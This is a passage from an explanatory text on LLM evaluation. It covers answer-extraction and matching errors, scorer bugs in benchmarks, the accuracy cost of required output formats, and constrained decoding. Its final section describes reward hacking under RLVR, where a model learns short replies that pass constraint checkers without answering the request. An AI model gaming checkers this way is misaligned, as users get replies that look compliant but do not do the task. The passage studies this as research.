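| E: `sydney` | No | Wrong | `sydney` | Wrong |

Exact match gives a score of 20%. The tolerant scorer gives 80%, the true share of replies that name the right city. Its edits resemble those of IFEval's loose test, but they are harmless in a test of geography. Whether the violations should lower the model's score is a separate question.

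The tolerant scorer also fails some right answers. If a model writes "canberra" and then "Hope that helps!" on a new line, the scorer checks only the last line and marks the reply wrong. A scorer that checked the first line would accept that reply but reject C. Each rule relies on a guess about where models put their answers, which may be right for one model and wrong for another.

### Thirty-six models on fifteen tests

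In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) measured how many right answers an ordinary scorer misses. They ran 36 open models, with 135 million to 70 billion parameters, on 15 well-known tests. Six were multiple choice, four required the model to find an answer in a given passage, and five were open-form mathematics, where the model has to produce a number or formula. Every prompt told the model to end with "Final answer: X".

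A regex extracted whatever followed that marker, and a matcher chosen for the type of test checked it. Multiple-choice tests used exact match, and mathematics tests used Math-Verify, a Hugging Face program that compares mathematical expressions. Tests with answers from a passage used ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order.

The researchers gave a large language model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, each question, reply and reference answer and had it judge whether the reply was right. Eleven people then labelled a random sample of 3,212 replies and agreed with Nemotron on 97.5% of them. Of the 80 disagreements, a third involved replies that a reader could reasonably judge either way, 19% involved a person misreading something, and 17% involved Nemotron misreading something. Nemotron's labels are therefore about as reliable as careful human ones, though labelling mistakes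 could still account for an effect of a point or two on one test.

The table shows the scorer's result minus the accuracy according to the labels, in percentage points, and separates the two sources of loss. The last column shows the change in the model's rank among the 36, averaged over the tests of that type.

| Model and type of test | Total change | From parse failures | From matching | Change in rank |
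|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B, mathematics | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 | Down 13.3 |
| Llama-3 70B, passages | −18.4 | −0.1 | −18.3 | Up 6.5 |
| Llama-3 70B, multiple choice | −1.1 | −1.1 | −0.1 | Up 1.3 |
| Qwen-3 32B, multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 | Down 17.6 |
| Qwen-3 32B, mathematics | −10.3 | −2.6 | −7.7 | Up 2.8 |
| Gemma-3 4B, multiple choice | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.5 | Up 6.2 |
| Gemma-3 4B, passages | −30.8 | 0.0 | −30.8 | Down 1.5 |

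Llama-3 70B lost nearly all its points in mathematics because the extractor couldn't find its answers. Parsing failed most often on MATH, a set of competition problems, where it failed on 92.1% of the model's replies. According to the labels, the model solved at least 73.1% of the problems, but the scorer gave it credit for at most 6.3%. The model was probably able to produce the required ending, since it did so in at least 92% of its replies on every multiple-choice test. It probably just tended to end mathematical solutions another way. Larger models generally had fewer parse failures, but on MATH the smaller Llama-3 8B had a much lower failure rate, 18.5%.

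A parse failure costs a point only if the hidden answer was right. If *f* is the share of replies that the extractor can't read, and *p* is the share of those that contain the right answer, then:

loss from parse failures = *f* × *p*

On MATH, 84.9% of Llama-3 1B's replies couldn't be parsed, a rate close to the 70B model's. These failures lowered the 1B model's score by only 25.5 points, while the 70B model lost 71.5, because about 30% of the 1B model's unparsed replies were right, compared with about 78% of the 70B model's. Similar failure rates therefore lower a stronger model's score more, so this kind of scoring tends to hide differences in ability.

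Qwen-3 32B had a different problem on multiple-choice tests. The extractor almost always found the required closing phrase, but the text after it often didn't match the reference letter. Writing "Final answer: C) 12 metres" instead of "Final answer: C" would cause this mismatch. That reply breaks the instruction to give only the letter, but any reader would know which option the model had chosen. The loss reached 37.7 points on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge. Qwen-3 4B lost only 3.2 points over the six multiple-choice tests, so the problem wasn't common to the whole Qwen family.

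Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues print one example of each kind of error. Llama-3 1B was asked what "the ISA" is in a passage about identity. It correctly expanded the abbreviation to Identity Structure Analysis but never wrote "Final answer:", so parsing failed. Falcon-3 7B solved a geometry problem and wrote the marker followed by the right number, 45, but the matcher rejected the answer because the model had wrapped the number in a LaTeX command that draws a box around it.

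Matching errors were most widespread on the passage tests. All four Gemma-3 models lost between 12 and 31 points there, with almost no parse failures, often because their answers were too wordy. The prompt required the exact words from the passage, and ROUGE-L penalises extra ones. Suppose that the reference is "1969" and the model answers "in the summer of 1969". The answer contains the whole reference, so recall is 1, but only one of its five words matches, so precision is 1/5. The usual combined score is

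2 × 1 × (1/5) / (1 + 1/5) ≈ 0.33,

which is below the cutoff of 0.5 that the researchers used by default. A scorer would mark the date wrong because of four harmless words.

### How scoring errors change a ranking

Rankings change because some models lose more points than others. Llama-3 70B lost 18.4 points on the passage tests but rose 6.5 places because many other models lost more. Gemma-3 4B rose 6.2 places on multiple choice, although its score barely changed.

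Qwen-3 32B was among the models that fell in rank, dropping an average of 17.6 places on multiple choice and 26 places out of 36 on GPQA. A developer choosing a model from those results could easily have rejected one of the stronger candidates because it added a few characters after the answer letter. These rank changes are scoring artefacts, since the labels come from the same replies and only the method of judging them differs.

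### A small trained judge

An LLM judge can avoid most of these losses, but a large one is expensive to run on every reply, and a small one may be too inaccurate to use. On MMLU, another multiple-choice test, an untrained 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model agreed with the labels only 50.2% of the time.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues therefore trained a specialised judge with 210 million parameters, also called BERT-as-a-Judge. It is an encoder, a type of model that reads a whole text at once and classifies it instead of writing a reply. It takes the question, the model's reply and the reference answer, and outputs the probability that the reply is right. Training it on about a million examples labelled by Nemotron took roughly 20 hours of processor time. It can judge a reply in about 0.2 seconds on an ordinary laptop.

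| Type of test | Regex and matcher | Regex, with the judge only for parse failures | Judge for every reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8% | 90.5% | 97.7% |
| Passages | 73.0% | 75.2% | 89.2% |
| Mathematics | 87.3% | 89.9% | 93.9% |

Each figure is the share of verdicts that agree with Nemotron's labels. A better extractor alone isn't enough. As the middle column shows, sending only the parse failures to the judge recovers a small part of the lost accuracy, because most remaining mistakes occur after the extractor has found an answer.

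The judge was trained on Nemotron's labels and is also scored against them here, so it could score well partly by copying Nemotron's mistakes. The human sample limits how much this could inflate its score. If people disagree with Nemotron on 2.5% of replies and the judge copies all of those mistakes, its 97.7% on multiple choice would still be about 95.2% against human labels. That is well above the regex's score, even if human agreement is somewhat lower on some of these tests.

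The judge also did well on replies from models left out of its training data. It did worse on answers drawn from passages, where about one verdict in nine disagreed with the labels, and on some very hard mathematics. On Ministral-3 3B's replies to the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the judge agreed with the labels 17 times and the regex 24 times. The extractor had failed on 26 of those replies, and many may have hit the 2,048-token limit before reaching an answer. A regex rejects such a reply automatically, but a judge has to detect that the solution is unfinished.

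### A linguistics olympiad with a strict answer sheet

The models in that study are open, and many are small. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) found similar losses in frontier models. It tested them on the individual problems from the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad, where school students work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few examples. The models couldn't have seen the problems before.

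Most tasks required a list of answers, either as JSON or with one answer per line and no numbering. The scorer compared each answer with the reference in the same position. Suppose the references are "mountain", "river" and "dog", and a model puts "Here are my answers:" on a line above those three words. The scorer compares the added line with "mountain", "mountain" with "river" and "river" with "dog", so a model with three right answers scores zero. A missing line also misaligns every answer after it.

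Sánchez and colleagues scored the replies twice, first as written and then after a custom parser had removed Markdown and item labels and split up JSON lists. The score combines the share of exact matches with a measure of partial character overlap between the answer and the reference.

| Model | Score before parsing | Score after parsing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.0 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.2 | 52.2 |
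| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 49.6 | 56.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 45.2 | 45.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9 | 41.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 30.5 | 45.0 |
| MiniMax M3 | 2.5 | 10.6 |

The repair raised Claude Opus's score by 14.1 points and GLM-5.2's by 14.5, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi gained nothing. Gemini overtook GPT-5.6 Sol, and GLM went from well behind DeepSeek to ahead of it. Members of the olympiad's official jury then graded the two frontier models with the best automatic scores, so without the repair they would have graded GPT-5.6 Sol instead of Gemini.

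Even before the repair, Opus matched the expected line format on 13 of the 14 tasks (92.9%). Yet the repair raised its exact-match score by 15.3 points, about twice what one task in 14 could normally contribute. The parser must also have fixed answers in replies with the right number of lines, perhaps by removing labels or asterisks. A model that usually follows the overall format can therefore still lose many points to formatting errors.

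The jury's grades are some evidence that the repaired score was more accurate. The jury gave Opus 79.5 points out of 100, enough for a gold medal. The automatic score was 18.5 points lower than that before the repair and 4.4 points lower afterwards, though the two scales aren't directly comparable because the jurors also graded Opus's explanations.

A custom parser can favour some models if its writers fix the mistakes they notice in those models' replies but overlook mistakes in others. Sánchez and colleagues reduced this risk by tuning their extraction script on an older set of linguistics problems, though they also had to write repair rules for the frontier models' replies. They report that parsing never lowers a score, but in their results Gemma 4 31B fell from 23.3 to 23.2.

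The olympiad project also held an open competition for teams running small models on limited hardware. Output handling became a large part of the contest, and 34 of the 46 teams wrote regexes to extract answers. The winning team more than doubled the score of the organisers' best baseline with the same underlying model, though some of that gain came from better sampling.

### Bugs in the scorer

Some scorers reject answers that follow the instructions, unlike in the olympiad, where the models had departed from the prescribed form. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, found an example in LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks. In one task, the model receives a tax case and instructions to state the amount owed first, but the scorer deletes every decimal point before it reads the number.

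In one case the reference answer is $259,487 and a model's reply begins with $259,487.13. Without its decimal point, this becomes 25,948,713, about a hundred times too large. The scorer accepts an amount *p* for a reference *r* if

|*p* / (*r* + 0.1) − 1| < 0.1,

which allows an error of about 10%. It would accept $235,000, which is wrong by more than $24,000, but it rejects an answer that differs from the reference by 13 cents. Whole-dollar answers avoid the problem entirely, so the bug penalises models for being precise.

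The formula also fails when the correct tax is zero. With *r* = 0, an answer of zero gives |0 − 1| = 1, so the scorer rejects it. The only answers it could accept lie between 9 and 11 cents. This affects four of the 96 cases.

Xiao and Cai corrected both faults and rescored the same replies from three models:

| Model | Original scorer | Decimal points kept | Zero also corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
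| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 8 of 96 | 87 | 91 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 9 of 96 | 83 | 87 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8 of 96 | 84 | 88 |

Luna went from first place to last after the correction. The corrected scores are too close to show which model is best, but they show that the original scores were worthless as a measure of tax reasoning. Scores below 10% for three capable models should have raised suspicion, but a bug that lowered each score by five points would be much harder to notice.

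Markup causes a similar problem in document parsing, the task of turning a page into text and tables that software can use. Markdown writes bold as `**bold**` and HTML as `<b>bold</b>`. In *ParseBench-2*, Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list swapping one for the other among 90 harmless changes that shouldn't affect a score. They test a scoring method by making one known change to a correct output and measuring the effect. The table metric from their earlier benchmark lowered the score for 80% of harmless changes, while their new metric penalised none.

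The same approach can show whether a scorer detects real errors. Replacing 1,250 with 1250 should not lower the score, while replacing it with 1,350 should lower it a lot. Doulcet and colleagues work for LlamaIndex, whose own product ranks first on the benchmark. They also refined their metrics on the same scenarios they used to compare them with older ones, which favours the new metrics. Neither fact makes the method less useful, and any evaluator can use it to test a scorer before running any models.

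### When a wrong answer gets credit

An evaluator who has seen too many right answers rejected may loosen the scorer until it accepts wrong ones. The simplest lenient rule for the Australian question is to accept any reply that contains "canberra". This rule scores replies A to E correctly and allows a preamble or closing remark on any line. But it also accepts "sydney, not canberra", which is wrong, and "canberra or sydney", which hedges.

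Xiao and Cai demonstrated this fault in TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of simulated office work. In one task, an AI agent has to tell each manager the total cost of some equipment and whether the budget covers it. They wrote replies that had the right totals but reversed the decisions about the budget. The evaluator gave these replies full marks because it checked only for the totals.

A scorer can also reward a format error directly. ConditionalQA, a test of questions about policy documents, averages its results only over questions for which the results file contains a prediction. When Xiao and Cai asked for answers in JSON, 53 of Gemma's 285 predictions were missing, and the official scorer simply left those questions out. Gemma scored 58.0%, almost level with Haiku's 58.6%, although Haiku had no missing predictions. Counting the missing ones as zero reduced Gemma's score to 47.2%, because

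58.02% × 232 / 285 ≈ 47.23%.

Luna's score fell from 52.3% to 47.9% when its 24 missing predictions were counted as zero. Zero may be too harsh if some of the lost replies contained right answers, but leaving them out rewards a model for failing on the questions it is most likely to get wrong.

Partial credit can also be too generous. The olympiad jury gave the two small competition systems it graded 5.9 and 2.5 points, while their automatic scores were 19.8 and 14.6. Part of the difference comes from the jury's marks for explanations, which aren't included in the automatic score. Another part comes from the credit for overlapping characters, which a model can earn by copying words from the problem. The automatic scores were slightly too low for the strongest models, so they showed a smaller gap between weak and strong models than the jury's scores did.

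When both kinds of error occur on the same test, they can cancel out and leave a score that looks accurate. Let *u* be the share of replies that the scorer wrongly rejects and *o* the share that it wrongly accepts. The score is then off by *o* − *u*, while the share of wrong verdicts is *o* + *u*. On GPQA, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that the regex overstated Gemma-3 1B's accuracy by only 2.5 points but disagreed with the labels on 13.6% of the replies. Solving the two equations gives

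*o* = (13.6 + 2.5) / 2 ≈ 8.1 and *u* = (13.6 − 2.5) / 2 ≈ 5.6.

The scorer apparently wrongly accepted about 8% of the replies and wrongly rejected nearly 6%. Some of the 8% may be Nemotron's mistakes, since exact match seems unlikely to be wrong often about a single letter. It could be wrong if a model argues for one option and then writes the letter of another.

### Checking a scorer by hand

An evaluator can estimate how often a scorer rejects right answers and accepts wrong ones by reading a sample of replies. They should sample accepted and rejected replies separately, because a single random sample may contain very few of the rarer kind. The people labelling the replies shouldn't see the scorer's verdicts, and they need a rule for hedged answers before they start.

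Suppose that a scorer accepts 600 of a model's 1,000 replies, and that people label 100 accepted and 100 rejected ones. They find that three of the accepted replies are wrong and 25 of the rejected ones are right. If *a* is the share the scorer accepted, *w* the share of accepted replies that are wrong and *h* the share of rejected replies that are right, the corrected accuracy is

*a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*h* = 0.6 × 0.97 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.682.

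The model's accuracy is therefore about 68% instead of 60%. With samples of this size, the margin of error is about four percentage points, which is small enough to detect a fault like the one in LegalBench but not to separate two models that are a point apart.

Evaluators need to check a separate sample of replies from each model. Checking only Llama-3 70B's multiple-choice replies would have revealed almost nothing wrong with the scorer that lowered Qwen-3 32B's score by 23.8 points. Evaluators can tell whether to repair the extractor or the matcher by sorting the wrongly rejected replies into parse failures and matching errors.

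Labellers should work from the question as well as the reference answer, because the reference may be wrong. In a tax test called RuleArena, the program that produced the references did not apply an instruction to enter zero when a subtotal was negative. Xiao and Cai found that correcting this changed 27 of the 300 references. A labeller who only compared replies with the original references would have confirmed the scorer's mistakes.

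## Whether requiring a format makes answers worse

A better extractor can recover a right answer from a badly formatted reply, but it can't help if the format requirement made the model get the answer wrong. A model may solve a word problem in ordinary prose and then slip on the arithmetic when it has to write its working inside a JSON object. The second reply can parse perfectly and still be wrong. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, define the loss as

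format tax = accuracy with free-form replies − accuracy when a format is required.

If a model solves 80 of 100 problems when it can answer in any format and 74 when it must use JSON, the format tax, or loss in accuracy, is six percentage points. A negative tax means the format helped. Developers can impose a format by requesting it in the prompt or by enforcing it with software while the model writes, and researchers disagree about which of these causes the loss.

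### How constrained decoding works

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software around it picks one. Constrained decoding adds a grammar, a formal description of the required format, and blocks every token that would break it. It then rescales the other probabilities so that they add up to one. For a token *t*:

*p*_constrained(*t*) = *p*(*t*) / *Z* if the grammar allows *t*, and 0 otherwise,

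where *Z* is the total probability of the allowed tokens at that step.

Suppose the reply must be "yes", "no" or "unclear", and each of these is a single token. The probabilities here are invented.

| Token | Probability before | Allowed | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably | 50% | No | 0% |
| yes | 30% | Yes | 60% |
| no | 10% | Yes | 20% |
| unclear | 10% | Yes | 20% |

*Z* is 0.5, so each allowed token's probability doubles. The label is certain to be valid, but a reader can't tell from the output that the model's most likely word was outside the list. In the same way, a JSON grammar blocks "Sure" at the start of a reply and allows an opening brace.

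Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that this blocking can't lower accuracy under certain conditions. The prompt and the model's reasoning must stay the same, and the grammar must allow the right answer. The probability of writing the right answer *Y* then becomes

*p*(*Y*) / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*ₜ),

with one *Z* for each of its *t* tokens. No *Z* is greater than one, so the probability either rises or stays the same. If "yes" is right in the example, it rises from 30% to 60%.

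The proof doesn't settle the dispute, because a grammar can also change the reasoning. For example, a grammar that permits only an answer field stops the model from writing out its working first. Nguyen and colleagues accept that accuracy can rise or fall in such cases. They also count a right answer in the wrong form as an error, so some of the guaranteed gain comes only from fewer parse failures.

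### The 2024 study that began the dispute

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B. The models answered freely, followed a format requested in the prompt, used JSON mode (a setting that guarantees valid JSON), or answered freely and then converted the answer to the format. On reasoning tasks, JSON mode usually did worst and free answers did best. On classification tasks, JSON mode often did as well as the other methods, or better.

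In a task that involved joining the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 put the "answer" field before the "reason" field in every JSON-mode reply. A model writes from left to right, so the reasoning came too late to affect the answer. This result therefore measures the effect of answering without reasoning first, not the effect of writing braces and quotation marks.

Stricter enforcement didn't always make answers worse. Tam and colleagues also tried a newer OpenAI feature that enforces a complete schema, meaning field names and types as well as valid JSON. With it, GPT-4o-mini scored 86.1% on the last-letter task, compared with 76.0% in JSON mode and 83.1% in free text. The model also scored higher with this feature than in JSON mode on the two other reasoning tasks.

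Tam and colleagues used a language model to extract the answers and concluded that parsing errors weren't the main cause of the losses. That holds for GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. Its score fell from 76.0% to 49.3% when the prompt specified a JSON schema, but only 0.13% of its JSON replies failed to parse. The conclusion is much less convincing for Claude 3 Haiku, whose score fell from 86.5% to 23.4%. The paper reports a 60% parsing error rate for the same model, task and format, which is enough to explain nearly the whole drop.

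Kurt wrote the rebuttal *Say What You Mean* for .txt, a company that makes structured generation software. Nguyen and colleagues cite it as an argument that the loss comes from unfair comparisons between constrained and unconstrained conditions. If the two conditions use different prompts, a lower score could come from the prompt, the format enforcement or both.

### A loss that starts with the request

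Lee and colleagues designed their study to separate the two. They tested six open and four closed models with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The tasks were competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and open-ended writing. The formats included a field for reasoning, so the models could still show their working. In the main comparison, the models had no separate reasoning phase before the reply.

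Lee and colleagues tested the open models on the three tasks with right answers, in 144 combinations of model, task, format and whether the format was enforced. They found a statistically significant loss in 72 combinations and a significant gain in four. If formats had no effect, chance alone would produce three or four significant results in each direction at their 5% threshold, so chance could account for the gains but not the losses.

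The next experiment kept the prompt the same and switched format enforcement on or off. Requesting the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, 36 showed it when the prompt only requested the format. Enforcement raised the share of valid replies from 55.7% to 92.2% but didn't improve accuracy, so broken JSON alone doesn't explain the lost accuracy.

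Lee and colleagues kept formatting errors out of these figures by accepting correct answers even when the format was invalid. Their program first tried to parse the required structure and, if that failed, searched the text with a regex. This worked for multiple-choice letters but missed many mathematical answers surrounded by markup, so they had GPT-5.4 nano judge whether each mathematical answer was equivalent to the reference. The change reduced the average tax on mathematics from 10.1 points to 6.6, so about a third of the apparent tax was a scoring artefact.

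For the writing task, the judge scored the prose again with the LaTeX commands removed, to check whether the markup was lowering the scores. GPT-5 nano lost 4.8 points with the markup and 4.0 without it, so most of the loss came from the writing itself.

Three of the closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, showed almost no decline on the reasoning tasks when the prompt requested a format. On average they gained between one and three points, while the older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2. Lee and colleagues can't tell from outside why the newer models were more robust.

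GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on mathematics when software enforced an XML grammar. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" and never did the calculation. Its JSON scores held up, and Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained it mainly for JSON.

### Measurements that blame the grammar

In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) tested three open models and reached the opposite conclusion. Each model answered 200 GSM8K problems with no required format, with JSON requested, and with a JSON grammar enforced. Verma ran every condition five times.

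| Measure | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free reply | 90.9% | 73.8% | 83.9% |
| Accuracy, JSON requested | 95.1% | 79.5% | 80.5% |
| Accuracy, JSON enforced | 93.9% | 75.1% | 55.2% |
| Cost of the request | −4.2 | −5.7 | 3.4 |
| Cost of the grammar | 1.2 | 4.4 | 25.3 |

The last two rows are in percentage points, and a negative cost is a gain. Verma concludes that the tax comes from the decoder, not the request. But the two costs add up to the format tax as Lee and colleagues define it, and that total is negative for Qwen3 and gpt-oss. Both did slightly better with enforced JSON than with no format, though Verma warns that the enforced gpt-oss score is noisy. The case for a large decoder tax therefore depends almost entirely on Llama.

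Verma's first measurement contained an error that other studies could easily make. Qwen3-8B scored only 27.2% in the free condition, although it normally gets about 92% on this test. Verma had left the model's thinking mode on in that condition, and its long reasoning hit the token limit before it reached an answer. Verma says this error created a false 27-point format tax. The direction is puzzling, since a free score that is too low should make the format look helpful. Either way, the comparison was between a truncated reply and a complete one, and Verma repeated it with thinking switched off for every model.

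### Limited capacity and lost room for reasoning

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that a format is costly only when a model is already near the limit of what it can do. The main tests used 100 problems from the hardest level of a competition mathematics set. GPT-4o-mini's results depended heavily on how it had to reply:

| Form of reply | Accuracy | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Free, step by step | 60% | 752 |
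| JSON mode without a schema | 51% | 436 |
| Long JSON schema in the prompt | 34% | 852 |
| Forced function call | 10% | 328 |

The nine-point loss in JSON mode wasn't statistically significant, but the two larger losses were. In the forced function call, the model returned only the values for the function's parameters, so it had almost no room to work out the problem first. The 50-point loss is therefore mostly due to removing the written reasoning.

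The long schema differs because it required detailed working: the known values, an approach and a series of verified steps. Fan compared it with a prose prompt for the same analysis with no set format. Over repeated runs, GPT-4o-mini scored 62.3% with the short free-form prompt, 53.7% with the detailed prose prompt and 34.3% with the schema. The longer instructions account for about nine points of the loss, and the format for the other 19.

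For Claude Haiku 4.5, much of the apparent format effect was truncation, the same kind of problem Verma found. Its score fell from 88.7% in free text to 52.5% with the long schema, but 49% of the JSON replies hit the 2,048-token limit. With a limit of 8,192, it scored 84.0%. GPT-4o-mini never hit the 2,048-token limit, and quadrupling the limit raised its score only from 34% to 36%.

Fan's explanation for GPT-4o-mini's result is that keeping track of brackets, fields and quotation marks competes with the mathematics. Lee and colleagues offer some indirect support. In their study, 71% of formatted replies were shorter than the free-form reply to the same question, and right answers turned wrong most often where the length had changed most. Some of those answers would have changed anyway, because the models sampled their tokens at random.

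Capacity is hard to measure separately from the losses it is supposed to explain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 had nearly the same free score, about 89%, yet only Haiku lost accuracy in the main experiment. Fan points out that on problems both models solved, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku used 665. That difference explains why Haiku ran out of tokens, but it doesn't show that the two models differ in general capacity.

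The claim that strong models can follow a format without giving worse answers also has a weakness. When Fan later repeated Sonnet's long-schema test, it scored 60% and 63%, down from 93%. Fan attributes the drop to changes in Anthropic's service, but Sonnet's scores in the other conditions stayed stable, so any such change must have affected only the long schema. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on 133 competition problems, a net loss of seven problems, which is too few to rule out chance.

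### Reconciling the results

Some models appear in more than one study, which lets us check whether the tasks and prompts explain the disagreement. Qwen3-8B lost 9.1 points on competition mathematics in Lee and colleagues' study when the prompt requested JSON, but the same kind of request raised its GSM8K score by 4.2 points in Verma's. Fan also found little effect on GSM8K, where JSON changed four models' scores by at most four points in either direction. Verma probably found no loss because GSM8K problems are easy.

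Asking for JSON raised Claude Haiku 4.5's mathematics score by about a point in *The Format Tax* but lowered its score by 36 points in Fan's main experiment. Fan used a 1,774-character schema prompt and a token limit one quarter of that in *The Format Tax*. With a light schema that had one field for reasoning, Haiku scored 90.3% in Fan's study, compared with 86.0% in free text, which is consistent with the result in *The Format Tax*.

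The share of the loss that comes from enforcement also varies by task. Lee and colleagues' average of 1.6 points covers every format and task. For JSON on mathematics alone, averaging their results for the six open models gives a loss of 6.6 points from requesting the format and a further 4.3 from enforcing it. Verma's losses of 1.2 points for Qwen3 and 4.4 for gpt-oss are broadly consistent with that.

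One possible explanation for Llama's 25.3-point loss is that the grammar left the model too little room to reason. When Fan asked GPT-4o for a JSON object with an answer and no reasoning, its accuracy fell from 56.3% to 17.0%, so a missing reasoning field can easily cause a loss of this size. Verma's chapter doesn't include the schema, and the book comes without code, so outsiders can't check whether this happened to Llama. The other two models lost little with the same schema, but they may have been less affected by whatever it left out.

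Grammars also control where a reply stops, which most comparisons don't account for. Lee (2026), who wasn't involved in *The Format Tax*, tested this in *Repair, Not Improvement* with small models that had to choose one of ten tools or decline to use any. On prompts where declining was right, stopping the smallest model's Korean replies after one line lowered accuracy by 20.0 points. Adding the grammar then raised it by 19.5 points. Comparing only free and constrained replies would have shown a loss of half a point and missed both effects. Choosing a tool differs from doing mathematics, but an early stop could also cut off a calculation.

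The scoring rule explains another apparent contradiction. Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models and report that enforcement matched or improved accuracy whenever the prompt and the expected format were the same. They mark an answer wrong if their program can't extract it, whereas Lee and colleagues accept it if it is right. Enforcement mainly repairs the form of a reply, so it looks better under Nguyen and colleagues' rule. It also helps when the task is only to produce a valid object. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) tested 100 requests for JSON that had to match a given schema. Every model did better with a JSON grammar than without one, and better still with a grammar built from the schema.

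Most of the disagreement therefore comes from how hard the task is, how long the schema is and how much room the model has to work through the problem. On hard problems, just asking for a format can lower the accuracy of many open models. Whether enforcing the format with a grammar lowers accuracy much further depends on the model and the grammar. Only Llama's unexplained result and GPT-5.4 nano's trouble with formats other than JSON suggest that this further drop can be very large.

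### Answering first and formatting second

If writing in a format interferes with reasoning, the model can solve the problem first and format the answer afterwards. Lee and colleagues tested a two-pass method in which the first prompt contains only the task. The second prompt contains the model's free-form answer and an instruction to put it into the required format.

This significantly improved accuracy over formatting in a single pass in 42 of 72 combinations of open model, task and format, and significantly lowered it in two. The average gain was 6.8 points. Letting the model think before a single formatted reply raised accuracy by 9.2 points on average but significantly lowered it in 11 of the 72 combinations.

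Only some of the 6.8 points can be recovered format tax. Qwen3-8B's two-pass score on the science questions was seven points above its free score, and copying the first answer into JSON couldn't produce that gain. The second prompt also repeats the question, so the model gets another chance to finish or correct its work. A fair test of formatting alone would give the free condition a second pass too.

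Fan tried a version in which a single prompt tells the model to think in ordinary text and then write the JSON. The share of the loss that this recovers is

(formatted afterwards − formatted throughout) / (free − formatted throughout).

For GPT-4o-mini, the three scores were 56.7%, 37.4% and 59.6%, so the recovery was

(56.7 − 37.4) / (59.6 − 37.4) ≈ 87%.

Haiku recovered about 80% of its loss, rising from 54.3% to 82.0%, compared with 89.0% without a required format. Raising its token limit had recovered about as much without any change to the prompt, so developers should check for truncation before adding a second step. The method also nearly eliminated the loss from function calling. GPT-4o-mini scored 59% when it could reason in one turn and call the function in the next, compared with 10% when it had to call the function immediately.

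The conversion can introduce its own mistakes, as Tam and colleagues saw with Llama 3 8B. Constrained decoding is most useful at this step, because the reasoning is already complete and the grammar can't interfere with it. On the last-letter task, Nguyen and colleagues had a second model extract the answer from the same free reasoning, once with constrained decoding and once without. The constraints raised the score from 60.7% to 66.1% for reasoning by Qwen3-1.7B and from 86.8% to 89.9% for reasoning by Qwen3.5-9B.

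A second call takes extra time and, by Lee and colleagues' estimate, roughly doubles the number of tokens. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) avoid the second call by turning on the grammar partway through a reply. The model reasons freely until it writes a trigger token, after which the software allows only tokens that fit the format.

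## Passing the checker without answering the request

Constrained decoding limits what a model can write but leaves the model itself unchanged. Developers can also train a model to follow constraints by rewarding replies that pass a checker. But a checker accepts any reply of the right form, so this training can teach the model to satisfy the constraint and neglect the request.

### How a checker becomes a reward

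Reinforcement learning from human preferences usually relies on a reward model, a second network that predicts which replies people would prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on the Tülu model, replaces the reward model with a program. A reply earns a fixed reward if the program accepts it and nothing otherwise. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

Pyatkin and colleagues used it to train models on constraints:

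1. They took requests from a public training set and added one or more constraints to each, drawn from IFEval's 25 types and 29 new ones. A list of conflicts kept out contradictory combinations.
2. The model wrote 16 replies to each prompt.
3. The checkers tested every reply, and a weighted sum of their verdicts gave the reward.
4. The training algorithm, GRPO, compared each reply's reward with the rewards of the other replies to the same prompt. It made replies with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

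Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, use the simplest version of the reward, which is the share of constraints met. For a reply *r* to a prompt with *n* constraints:

*V*(*r*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *v*(*r*, *cᵢ*),

where *v* is 1 if the checker for *cᵢ* accepts the reply and 0 otherwise. The request doesn't appear in this formula. Suppose a user asks for an explanation of the tides, all in lowercase and without commas, and the model writes four replies:

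| Reply | Lowercase | No commas | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 words on tides, with one capital | Fail | Pass | 0.5 |
| 300 words on tides, with two commas | Pass | Fail | 0.5 |
| 300 words on tides, with no capitals or commas | Pass | Pass | 1 |
| `the moon` | Pass | Pass | 1 |

The average reward is 0.75, so GRPO encourages the last two replies equally. Over many prompts, the short reply has an advantage because it has fewer chances to make a mistake. A model that learns to write "the moon" is reward hacking, which means increasing its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

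### What the training did to Tülu

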